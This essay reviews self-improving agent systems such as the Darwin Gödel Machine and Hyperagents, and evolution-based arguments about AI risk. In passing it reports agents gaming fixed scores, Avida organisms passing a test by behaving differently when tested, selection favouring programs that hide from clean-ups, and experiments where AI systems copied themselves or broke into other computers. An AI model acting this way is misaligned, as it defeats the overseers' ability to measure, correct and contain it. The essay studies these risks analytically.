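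How well a model edits a program depends on what it can see. According to *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), most such systems show the model one parent's failures, ask for a revision in a single call, and test it only afterwards. The paper's system, CoCoEvolve, lets the model search the whole record of earlier programs and try things out before settling on an edit. In one example, the model needed to know that all matching fees are added together, which the record of an earlier program showed but the parent's failures did not.

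In CoCoEvolve, people designed the better editing procedure. The next two systems leave some or all of that work to the evolving programs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that a change would be beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real programs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tests its changes instead. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Darwin Gödel Machine works and then extends it.

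The system evolves coding agents. An agent is a program that passes a task to a language model and lets the model use tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The language model never changes. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Choose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Show a language model the parent's code, a record of a task it attempted and the test results, and ask for one general improvement. The model writes this up like a request to a software engineer.
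3. Have the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. Score the new agent on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it still runs.

The archive holds stepping stones as well as the current best agent, and the choice of parent gives them a real chance. In the version that Hyperagents uses, which is similar to the original, an agent with score *a* and *n* working children has the weight

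1/(1 + exp(−10(*a* − *m*))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *m* is the average of the three highest scores. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. With four agents and *m* = 0.5, the chances might look like this.

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |

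The best agent has only a 15 per cent chance because it already has four children. The worst still has a small one.

In 80 iterations, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on Polyglot, a test of changes to existing code, from 0.142 to 0.307. Because the same agent solves the tasks and edits its own code, getting better at coding may also make it better at editing itself. This doesn't carry over to other work, because getting better at judging scientific papers, for example, wouldn't necessarily make an agent better at rewriting programs. The second step is also limited because people wrote its instructions for coding and the agents can't change them.

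### Hyperagents

A *hyperagent* is a single Python program that contains a task agent, which does the scored work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit itself because its code is part of the program.

Zhang and colleagues started with very simple parts. The task agent made one call to a language model and returned the answer. The meta agent received an instruction to modify any part of the code, the location of the earlier results, and the number of iterations left. The loop and the archive are like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the parent's meta agent decides what to improve instead of leaving this to a separate step.

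The system's first test was coding, where it raised the Polyglot score from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain similar to its predecessor's. It then ran on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a paper on AI and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function that a learning program then uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. During evolution the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does better by jumping than by standing tall.

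The table gives median scores on test tasks that played no part in selection. Each evolving system had five runs of 100 iterations.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the starting meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
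| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The edits became more systematic. In one run, an early version tried to improve paper review by telling the task agent to be rigorous and critical, but this was unreliable. Fifteen generations later, the meta agent concluded that it should "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It replaced the rigorous, critical persona with a checklist of weaknesses and explicit rules for accepting or rejecting a paper. Meta agents also built tools that nobody had asked for, including a record of past scores and a file of notes for later versions. In one note, a meta agent described generation 55 as the most accurate but too harsh and generation 64 as better balanced, and proposed combining them.

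Zhang and colleagues describe these tools as emergent. Nobody specified them in advance, as with the functions in Lehman's collection of surprises. But programmers commonly use score logs and notes, and the language model's training data presumably contained many examples. Evolution had to select the familiar techniques that were useful here, which is easier than inventing new ones.

### What the scores leave open

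The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review exaggerates the improvement in judgement. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, so none of them counted. Acceptance is a yes-or-no question, so an agent with poor judgement can still get many cases right if it uses the required format. One evolved agent accepted 99 per cent of papers and was still correct on 49 per cent. The improvement in judgement is better described as a rise from roughly chance to 71 per cent, after the system had solved the formatting problem.

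The same applies to the runs with the frozen meta agent. Their median score was exactly zero on a yes-or-no task, so most of them almost certainly never got the format right in 100 iterations. The paper-review results therefore show that evolving meta agents overcame an obstacle that the original one usually didn't, but not how much better they were at improving a reviewer that already worked. The results for robot reward design are more informative, because the frozen version made real progress there but still scored well below the evolving version (0.213 compared with 0.372, a statistically significant difference).

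Hyperagents had higher medians than the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but neither difference was significant, and with five runs only a large and consistent difference would be. The result supports the narrower claim that Hyperagents can do about as well, with less human work, as a system whose instructions people rewrote for the new tasks.

In the test without the archive, each new hyperagent replaced its parent, whatever its score. Removing the archive thus removed selection as well as the stepping stones, and the poor results don't show which of the two mattered more. A version that kept only the best agent so far would have separated their effects.

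### Which parts evolve

Earlier experiments let numerical settings, operators, encodings or selection rules evolve, usually one at a time. A hyperagent can change several of these together, but it can't completely change any of them.

| Part | What the program can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The number of model calls and retries | The number of iterations and the time limit for each |
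| Operator | The meta agent's code, prompts, tools and memory | The language model that writes the edits |
| Encoding | How the program organizes its code and prompts | Python, and the way the model responds to a prompt |
| Selection rule | The choice of parents, in one extra experiment | The tasks and the scoring |

In these systems, the operator changes most. One evolved meta agent adjusted the size of its edits, attempting fundamental changes while more than five iterations remained and cautious ones near the end. This resembles the shrinking step size of an evolution strategy, except that the size of the edits depends on how many iterations remain rather than on the success of recent changes.

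The evaluator scores only the task agent, so selection can improve the meta agent only indirectly. This improvement is also delayed, because the parent's meta agent makes the child, and a new meta agent has no effect until its own program has offspring. Frans and Witkowski's model had the same delay, which selection could overcome only when many genotypes survived each generation. The archive meets this condition because no working program ever leaves it. In Clune's Avida experiments, organisms with useful mutation rates died out before the benefit appeared, whereas a low-scoring hyperagent can stay in the archive and become a parent many iterations later. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the lineages leading to the best agents included lower-scoring agents.

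In the extra experiment, the rule for choosing parents started out random, and the agents could rewrite it. The newest agent's rule determined the next parents.

| Rule for choosing parents | Average score on the two tasks |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the agents | 0.491 |
| Written by people | 0.532 |

None of the differences was significant. Within a few iterations of every run, the agents had rewritten the rule as a version of a textbook method called UCB, which adds a bonus to the scores of agents that have had few children. The bonus is a constant times √(ln(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)), where *N* is the total number of children and *n* is the number the agent has had. With 99 children in total, the bonus is 2.1 times the constant for an agent with no children and 0.7 times the constant for an agent with eight.

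Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the complexity and sensitivity of the rewritten rules. Weak selection on the rules may also have contributed. If the newest agent's rule picks an excellent parent from another line, the child inherits its code from that parent, not from the newest agent. Unlike a good step size, a good rule therefore doesn't reliably spread with the success it causes.

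The agents could not change the scoring in any experiment. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed partly to stop agents from gaming it, but an agent can still exploit weaknesses in a fixed score, as Krcah's falling poles did.

### Testing the improver separately

Measurement noise can make a system's scores rise even if the system never improves. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate the effect for a loop that tests 99 proposals, all exactly as good as the starting program. If the loop accepts every proposal that scores higher than the current program, it accepts 4.2 on average, and the final score is about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise above the first. On 100 yes-or-no tasks with a true accuracy of 60 per cent, the standard deviation is about 5 points, so the apparent gain would be about 12 points. Real programs tested on the same tasks tend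 to make similar errors, which reduces the effect. Scoring the final program on unused tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes this bias.

A real gain may also come from a program that is easier to improve rather than from a better improver. Suppose any improver can add 0.1 to program A's score and 0.8 to program B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as effective, although the two are equally good. In an ordinary run, the program and its improver change together, so more data from the same run won't separate their effects. Chen and colleagues recommend a *swap test*, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting program and the same budget and compares the programs they produce.

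The transfer experiments in Hyperagents come close to this. The new task was to grade solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From each of the five earlier runs, Zhang and colleagues took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most, which is a measure of evolvability. They discounted later generations, so a child that scored 0.10 higher than the hyperagent counted as 0.06, and a grandchild with the same gain counted as 0.036. They then froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations, and recorded the gain of the best one.

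Chen and colleagues examined the study in October 2026 and did not count this as a swap test, because the task agent had moved to the new task along with the meta agent. The November 2026 revision addresses this objection by moving each agent separately.

| Part taken from the earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
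| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows compare the original meta agent with evolved ones on the same starting program. The worst result with an evolved meta agent is far above the best result with the original. This is good evidence that the meta agents had become better at making improvements, and that this ability carried over beyond the tasks on which they evolved. Meta agents from the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost no gain in a similar test.

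Part of each gain came from repairing the output format, which had again caused the starting task agent to score 0.0. Separating this from better grading would require the score of the starting agent with only its format repaired. The budgets were also equal only in the number of iterations. An evolved meta agent may call the language model more often within an iteration, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

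Tests as careful as this are rare. Chen and colleagues searched for studies that mention *recursive self-improvement*, the usual name for a system whose improvements help it to make further improvements. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) points out that researchers now also use the term for loops that change only prompts, tools and memory while the model stays frozen. Of the studies that applied the term to their own system, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Seven others compared a run in which the improver could change with a run in which it couldn't, as Promptbreeder had done with its mutation-prompts. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same start.

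Three of the four swap tests favoured the later improver and one had mixed results. In one of the three, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a program's score and the updated one added 7.2 to that of an identical copy. Studies with unclear or disappointing results may be less likely to be published, although some are. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the program around an inner research agent, and its developers reported that their comparison of improvers was inconclusive.

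### Whether the gains compound

Self-improvement compounds only if each better improver produces a still better one. Chen and colleagues would accept that this was happening only if repeated swap tests showed growing gains. Two of the studies they list tested improvers from several successive rounds on the same starting program. Later improvers did better in both studies, but neither study clearly gave every improver the same budget.

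The longer runs in Hyperagents give little sign that improvements compound. Zhang and colleagues let the transferred hyperagents keep rewriting themselves for 200 iterations on mathematics grading. Their median score was 0.640, not significantly higher than the 0.610 of hyperagents that started from scratch. With their meta agents frozen, the transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations. The earlier runs seem to have provided a head start more than a faster rate of progress.

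Zhang and colleagues read the result more favourably. They point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores, so a small difference near the top may still matter. In another run, they combined an evolved meta agent with an existing hand-made grader, ProofAutoGrader, and raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. They also report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the scoring are fixed. Such a ceiling could hide further gains in the system's ability to improve itself. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

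The frozen language model may impose a ceiling too. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-modification must reach diminishing returns if the set of programs the system can reach stays the same and quality has an upper limit. New tools can enlarge that set even when the model's weights never change. A frozen model therefore plausibly limits how good the system can become, but doesn't guarantee that progress slows steadily toward that limit. The argument is theoretical, and the plateau in Hyperagents is compatible with either explanation.

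*FreeEvolve* (2026) gives a language-model agent control of the whole search, including the loop that people kept fixed in Hyperagents. Across four environments, the agent matched or outperformed hand-designed systems, and what it learned about running a search made later searches more successful. Every part of the experiment used Claude models, including the judges. If a judge misses the same flaws as the agent it scores, some of the measured gains may not be real.

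Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar assessment in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes, but no study has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

The programs in these experiments are built around a fixed language model. AI companies also use their models to help develop the next ones, and in this larger loop the model itself changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses whether this loop could keep progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Its basic economic model tracks *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train an equally capable language model.

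Efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder, and more efficient training produces more capable models, which then help with research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates if

*e*₁ + *e*₂ × *e*₃ > 1

where *e*₁ is the direct effect of efficiency on the pace of discovery, *e*₂ the effect of the models' capability on that pace, and *e*₃ the effect of efficiency on capability.

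Suppose the values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives a total of 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the pace of discovery rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The pace would have to double to keep the percentage growth rate constant, so the growth rate falls by about 13 per cent, even though AI is speeding up the research. If *e*₂ were 1.0, the total would be 1.2, the pace would rise by a factor of 2.3, and the growth rate would rise by about 15 per cent. Automating the research therefore won't make growth accelerate if the difficulty of finding new discoveries increases fast enough.

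An acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the computation for the second process lowers the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again lowers the total to 62.5, but further halvings can never bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect the largest improvements where results are easy to check, which is also where program evolution works best.

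Their rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI capability. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From the speed-ups reported for AI engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. This suggests that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

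## What evolution can and cannot tell us about trained neural networks

Gradient descent, not evolution, produced the language models inside these self-rewriting programs. But people who worry about future AI systems often base their arguments on evolution, because natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Some infer that trained networks will pursue goals their developers never intended, and others that AI abilities will grow suddenly. A newer argument is that the way a search reaches a solution shapes the network's internal structure. Evolution and gradient descent can follow the same equation under certain conditions, but this doesn't settle any of these arguments, because they depend on details the equation leaves out.

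### From human goals to the goals of trained networks

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the best-known argument about goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call gradient descent and natural selection *base optimizers*, because both search for systems that score well. Sometimes the system a base optimizer finds also searches, by comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best serves some objective. They call such a system a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta") and its objective a *mesa-objective*. In deep learning, a mesa-optimizer is a network that carries out some optimization process, not a separate agent inside it.

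The argument from human evolution has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection favours organisms with high *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts their own offspring and, in proportion to kinship, the extra offspring they help relatives to have.
2. It produced humans, who pursue goals of their own, and few of them care how common their genes become.
3. Training a neural network resembles natural selection, because both favour good performance and neither installs a goal directly.
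4. Therefore a network that pursues goals may pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they draw a much stronger conclusion. They expect a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to have goals its developers didn't intend, and to kill everyone in pursuing them.

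The taste for sweetness shows how a goal that once promoted fitness can stop doing so. For most of human history, sweet food contained energy, so people who liked sweetness ate well. Artificial sweeteners satisfy the same taste but provide almost no energy. Something similar could happen in training. Suppose a network pursues a substitute goal that leads to the same action as the intended goal in 999 of 1,000 training cases. It scores only 0.1 percentage points lower than a network with the intended goal. If conditions change and the two goals lead to the same action only half the time, the network acts wrongly in 50 per cent of cases.

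One objection to this argument is that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have departed from any. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this objection but also repairs the argument by treating fitness as the counterpart of a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Humans don't want to maximize their fitness, so trained systems may not want to minimize their loss. The repaired argument needs only the kind of selection that Price's equation describes. It no longer claims that humans departed from evolution's goals, only that selecting for a result needn't produce a desire for that result.

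Humans evolved under selection for genetic fitness and don't generally pursue it as a goal, but they may be a special case. Most organisms, such as plants, don't pursue goals in this sense, and for nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could have wanted it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. This removes one possible cause of a mismatch between what a system is selected for and what it pursues, but a model could still understand a goal without adopting it, just as biologists understand inclusive fitness and still use contraception.

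The comparison between training and natural selection is the weakest part of the argument. Selection changes genes, which influence what a person finds pleasant or painful, and the person then acquires goals through learning. Critics therefore think the development of a person's values within one lifetime is a better model of training than the evolution of the species. The evidence from that comparison is mixed. People come to value many things their reward circuits respond to, such as food and company, but they also come to value mathematics and stamp collections.

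Training also gives much more detailed feedback than natural selection does. A mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per cent has only about a 0.2 per cent probability of avoiding early loss by chance, while gradient descent can act on an equally small difference at every step, provided noise doesn't hide it. But if the substitute goal and the intended one agree in every training case, no method that relies on the score can distinguish them.

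Developers can correct a bad score when they notice its effects, which natural selection can't do, but they may not notice. Ofria's Avida organisms passed his test by reproducing slowly in the test environment and fast elsewhere. The organisms had no goals, so they didn't have a mesa-objective, but the case shows that selection on test results can produce behaviour that differs outside the test.

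These objections don't refute a conclusion that says only "may", since one example is enough to show that selection for a result can produce agents that want something else. But one example can't show how often this happens, and human evolution provides only one example of an agent that could reflect on the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on how often it happens, so they need evidence from trained networks or an argument about training that doesn't rely on evolution.

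### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn". He expects AI systems at some point to start working very well in domains far beyond their training, much as humans can reshape the world and chimpanzees can't. He also expects that their *alignment*, the agreement between their goals and those of the people in charge, won't extend to these domains. He doesn't argue for this view at length in the post, but others have argued for it from evolution, as follows.

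1. Natural selection built a much faster optimizer than itself, the learning human brain.
2. Human abilities then grew enormously within a tiny span of evolutionary time.
3. The goals that had once served reproduction did not extend to the new conditions as well as the abilities did.
4. Gradient descent will also build something that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them.
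5. Therefore AI abilities will leap ahead in a short stretch of training, and alignment won't keep up.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Selection shapes a genome, and the genome builds a brain that has to learn almost everything. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, at two bits each, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection, so the genome can specify only general rules for growing and adjusting connections, not the strength of each one.

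An animal may learn a lot in its lifetime, but most of that learning is lost when it dies, and selection then changes the genes only slightly. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. If each generation adds a tenth of a lifetime's learning to what it inherits, the total reaches ten lifetimes' worth after 100 generations, with no change in the genes. According to Pope, human abilities grew so fast because a huge amount of learning had previously been lost.

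Training stores what a network learns directly in its weights, and the next step starts from those weights, so there is no comparable lost learning to recover. If Pope is right, the human case gives no reason to expect a leap during training, although one might still happen for another reason.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Pope's conclusion is too broad. He points out that explaining one development in human history doesn't stop evolution from being evidence about other things. If people could cite only cases whose mechanism applied directly to AI, they would have to give up most arguments from past examples. That is a fair objection to ruling out the comparison entirely. But a known difference in mechanism is still a good reason to give a past case less weight, so the objection doesn't restore the premise that gradient descent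 will build a much faster optimizer.

Another reply is that other animals also hand down learned behaviour. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching others. Culture by itself therefore can't explain why only humans' capabilities grew so quickly. Until someone knows what else was needed, it is hard to be sure that AI training lacks it.

Training may also waste less learning than deployment does. When a language model solves a hard problem in a conversation, its weights usually don't change, so the solution is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it. A system that stored such solutions and shared them among thousands of copies would keep that learning, a change similar to the one Pope describes in humans. Agents that leave notes for later versions of themselves already do this on a small scale.

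In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes raises a different objection to the evolutionary comparison. He distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a trained program that plays Pac-Man, from the outer algorithm that edits it. In human evolution, the inner algorithm is the brain and the outer one is natural selection. AI development would follow the same pattern if an automated search invented the learning algorithm of an *AGI*, an AI with general abilities like those of humans. Byrnes expects people to invent it themselves, as they invented the learning algorithms now in use. In that case, natural selection corresponds to the programmers, and training corresponds to learning within a lifetime.

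Automated search has produced some learning rules, including the evolution strategy that Lange and colleagues evolved. Language models can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, using a procedure that no programmer wrote. These are only partial exceptions, since people designed the networks and wrote the gradient descent that trains language models, but they make it less safe to assume that the important learning algorithm will always be one that people wrote and understand.

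Byrnes rejected this comparison, but in a later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he adopts the revised version, in which programmers take the place of evolution. He finds reasons in it for both reassurance and concern. The concern is that an AI that keeps learning without supervision could reach situations that nobody designed its rewards for. Similarly, evolution gave people a drive to explore, which presumably led them to learn about their surroundings, and some now satisfy it by exploring imaginary worlds in video games.

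The review also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities do. One reason is that applying a familiar value in a new field can be easier than mastering the field. A person who knows no chemistry can still tell that poisoning a river is wrong. Byrnes suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. The optimistic view fits a system whose work people keep checking, and the pessimistic one fits a system that has to develop new ideas by itself for a long time. He is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work.

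In a comment on the review, a reader argued that capabilities will probably grow smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing before the next. Byrnes replied with what he called an uncharitable paraphrase, that there has been no sharp left turn yet, so there never will be. The reader's argument is somewhat better than that, because it explains that small steps are safer since they leave time for corrections. But it assumes that problems show up while they are still small. Smooth progress on each part of a task can also produce an abrupt gain on the whole task, as with sums that need every step to be right. The reader accepted that self-improvement, especially with no person in the loop, could overturn the argument.

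Much of the dispute is about speed, but Soares's prediction about alignment doesn't depend on speed alone. Even if abilities spread gradually to new domains, alignment could fail to spread with them. Pope's account of culture addresses how fast human abilities grew much more than why human goals did not keep pace with them.

### The same image from two kinds of network

Arguments about goals and sudden leaps compare a species with a computer program, and the two are very different. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, between networks that people had evolved and networks trained by gradient descent to give the same output. Lehman and Stanley, who developed novelty search, are coauthors.

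The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. It showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more as parents, and the NEAT algorithm produced the next generation by mutating the networks that generated them. Users had no set target. Someone who noticed that an egg had begun to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots. Most possible images in this system are meaningless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting ones.

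Each image comes from one small network, which calculates the colour of one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y*, and distance from the centre, √(*x*² + *y*²). Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the image, and recording a single unit's activity at every pixel produces a picture of what that unit contributes. Researchers can therefore view everything the network does, which is impossible for a language model.

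The units use various mathematical functions, including sine waves and bell curves, some of which make regular patterns easy to produce. For example, a unit that calculates exp(−*x*²) outputs 0.78 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. If the rest of the network receives *x* only through this unit, the two halves of the picture must match, and changing any later weight changes both halves together. A network without such a unit can also draw a symmetrical picture, but it has to fit the left and right halves separately.

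The main example is an image of a skull produced by an evolved network. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers without changing its calculations. They then gave a second network the same architecture with random weights and trained it on the skull's pixels by *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from samples of the data. The two networks produce skulls that look the same.

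The networks are very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It contains only 24 distinct activity patterns. The trained copy has far more, many of them irregular patches unlike any part of a skull, and it seems to represent the two sides as symmetrical only in its final layer.

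Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing any weight distorted the skull in a meaningless way. They chose published examples that were typical but showed each network at its best, and they released the full set so that others could check.

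The trained copy's organization is called a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that ought to be independent change together. The opposite ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which keeps independent features separate and stores each regularity once, as a programmer might define a routine once instead of repeating it in ten files.

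The two skulls show that networks with the same output can have very different internal structures. Kumar and colleagues infer that the difference came from the path the search took. They also infer that large models trained in the usual way may have the same disorder, which could limit how well they generalize and learn.

The skull's ancestry supports the claim about the route. Symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth came later, well before anything looked like a skull. The skull built on those earlier forms, as EQU built on code for simpler functions. Gradient descent optimized directly for the final pixels, so nothing in the process favored establishing symmetry first.

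However, the two searches differed in several other ways. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, whereas the trained copy had its full size from the start. People, who like symmetry, chose the evolved images. They also saw the offspring of each image they bred from, so lines with interesting mutants were more likely to continue. A change to one weight is the kind of mutation that the skull's ancestors had undergone repeatedly, whereas the copy's training did not reward it for surviving such changes. The single-weight test may therefore favour the evolved network for the same reason that high mutation rates favour robust organisms in Avida.

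An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley separates two of these causes. In 2011 they used NEAT, without human users, to evolve networks towards images that Picbreeder users had discovered. The resulting networks had noticeably more units and connections than the originals. If size is a fair sign of disorder, the fixed target caused at least part of it, even though the networks were evolved. Kumar and colleagues accept this and say that gradient descent might avoid the disorder if it were used in a more open-ended way.

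Researchers checked several other explanations for the skull result. The trained copy might have represented symmetry across a combination of units rather than in any single one, but changing many weights together in random directions also broke up the trained skull and left the evolved one coherent. The disorder persisted in networks whose units all used ReLU, a standard activation function, and it appeared with two other Picbreeder images. One was a butterfly, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the patterns inside its trained copy as asymmetric and inconsistent with the butterfly's main structures.

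Three pictures are a very small sample, and Picbreeder users had singled out all three as successes. A network that learns one skull also cannot discover that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues say that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they leave that experiment to others.

The evidence from language models and image generators is more indirect. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. An image generator from March 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. A model with separate procedures for counting pencils and counting chickens would be expected to fail in this way. A single procedure that receives bad input could also produce these failures, and the outputs alone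 don't show which explanation is right. Studies of models' internal workings provide better evidence. One found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule about the sizes of the numbers, though a well-organized method could also use a shortcut for part of a sum.

It is also unclear how much the disorder matters. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests one possible consequence, that a network loses old abilities when it learns something new, and concludes that unified networks lose less. Those networks again come from Picbreeder, so the result is further evidence that structure affects later learning, but not that large language models have a disordered structure.

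### AI systems as a population under selection

The arguments so far treat training as the counterpart of evolution. AI systems could also evolve in the ordinary sense, if variants copied themselves at different rates and passed on their differences. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) examines this possibility. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and it distinguishes two scenarios.

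In the *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. Genetic algorithms work this way, as do searches that use language models to evolve prompts and programs. In the *ecosystem* scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment that determines which ones spread, and human control weakens. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved in Tierra although nobody rewarded them for exploiting other programs.

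Such systems would not have to be very intelligent to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Müller and colleagues, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, suggest that the level of complexity at which AI can evolve still greater complexity may be a more critical threshold than AGI.

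They also warn that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a population of a million programs contains 100 that are good at hiding, and that their offspring inherit this ability. Each clean-up removes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary programs but only 90 per cent of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again. The ratio of hidden to ordinary programs rises a hundredfold each time, so the hidden programs' share grows from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent after one clean-up and to 50 per cent after two.

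The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is much further off than this suggests. He and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is more like domestication than natural selection. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by choosing friendly ones, and AI companies can choose obedient systems. The more intelligent planners direct the process, the less reason there is to expect selfish traits, even in a competitive market. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own could be a grave danger, a point also made in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

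Müller and colleagues don't think domestication is a safe model for AI development. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk and wool, which don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that developers can evaluate a complex system only by its behaviour and so may miss rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures.

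Ofria's experiment gives both sides some support. He was a breeder in Müller and colleagues' sense, and his organisms still got around his test, but he noticed and stopped it.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that the abilities didn't come from evolution, but think these abilities make the ecosystem scenario possible. Evolution would also require heritable differences, for instance in prompts, tools or retrained weights, that affect how many copies survive. Computers normally copy a model's weights exactly, so a system that only copies itself produces a population of clones, with no heritable differences for selection to act on.

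Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the two scenarios useful but think regulators need a measurable boundary between them. They propose adding an assessment of evolvability to the usual checks on AI systems. The assessment would examine the whole system around a model, not just whether the model is capable or deceptive. This seems more useful than asking whether evolution in general makes AI dangerous, because replication, heredity, variation and selection can each be present or absent, and people can limit them separately. Müller and colleagues prioritize replication and want it kept under complete human control.

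### Evolution, genetic algorithms and gradient training compared

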